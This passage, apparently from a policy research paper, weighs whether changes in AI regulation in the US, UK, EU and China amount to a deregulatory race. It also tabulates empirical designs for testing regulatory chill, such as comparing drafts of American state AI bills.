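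The dates can't establish that the United States started a race, though the sequence looks like one. The new name isn't evidence that British officials test models less carefully, and a plan to lead in AI doesn't repeal any rules. The proposed delay in Europe is a real loosening, but it may have other causes. European companies had their own complaints about the AI Act, and Chinese progress in AI alarmed both Washington and Brussels. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also describes the American government pressing its allies to loosen their rules. A country that gives in to such diplomatic pressure lowers its standards as it would in a race, but it isn't competing for business.

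Other changes went in the opposite direction. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, the same month California's governor signed SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives had voted in May for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban never became law.

Even a precise date may be the wrong one to use. Legislators introduced SB 53 two weeks before Trump's order, but the law took effect almost a year after the order. Depending on which date a researcher chooses, California appears either to have acted before the federal government loosened its approach or to have tightened its rules in response. The executive order took effect at once, so comparing it with a law that needed nine months of debate would make the president appear to have moved first in almost any sequence. China's agencies can also change how strictly they enforce a rule without publishing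 anything.

With only four governments, no statistical method could distinguish between these explanations. Internal documents might, if they showed that officials considered a rival's particular decision before making their own. The European Commission's conditional carbon tax was unusually good evidence because the condition was written into the proposal. An AI law that made a safety rule depend on what another country does would also be stronger evidence than speeches.

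American states offer a better chance of a statistical test because there are fifty of them, and they record votes and publish successive drafts of their bills. The drafts could reveal regulatory chill. The California bill, for example, lost its audits during drafting, while its definition of catastrophe became broader. Researchers could test whether states drop demanding provisions more often after developers threaten to leave, or after a competing state rejects a similar bill. Federal attempts to ban state laws would affect every state at once, so the test would have to compare states with a lot to lose, such as those with many AI companies or data centers, with states that have little to lose.

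The table sets out what each design would need.

| Design | Data needed | AI counterpart | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal comparison | Standards before and after a law, for covered and exempt companies | California's SB 53 and its size thresholds | Early preparation and almost no exempt developers with usable records |
| Reaction function for companies | Repeated scores of what each developer does | Releases, testing and framework revisions | Too few developers, and policies that move them together |
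| Trade flows | Sales before and after rules tighten | Customers switching between models | New safeguards that arrive with better models |
| Factory location | Where companies expand | Launch dates by country | Other laws that delay launches |
| Abatement costs | Spending by type of work | Safety budgets and computing overhead | The riskiest work leaving the survey |
| Share prices | Listed companies and dated surprises | Reactions to new laws or revised frameworks | Effects too small to see |
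| Reaction function for governments | Dated rules, drafts and enforcement records | AI bills in American states | Federal action that affects every state |
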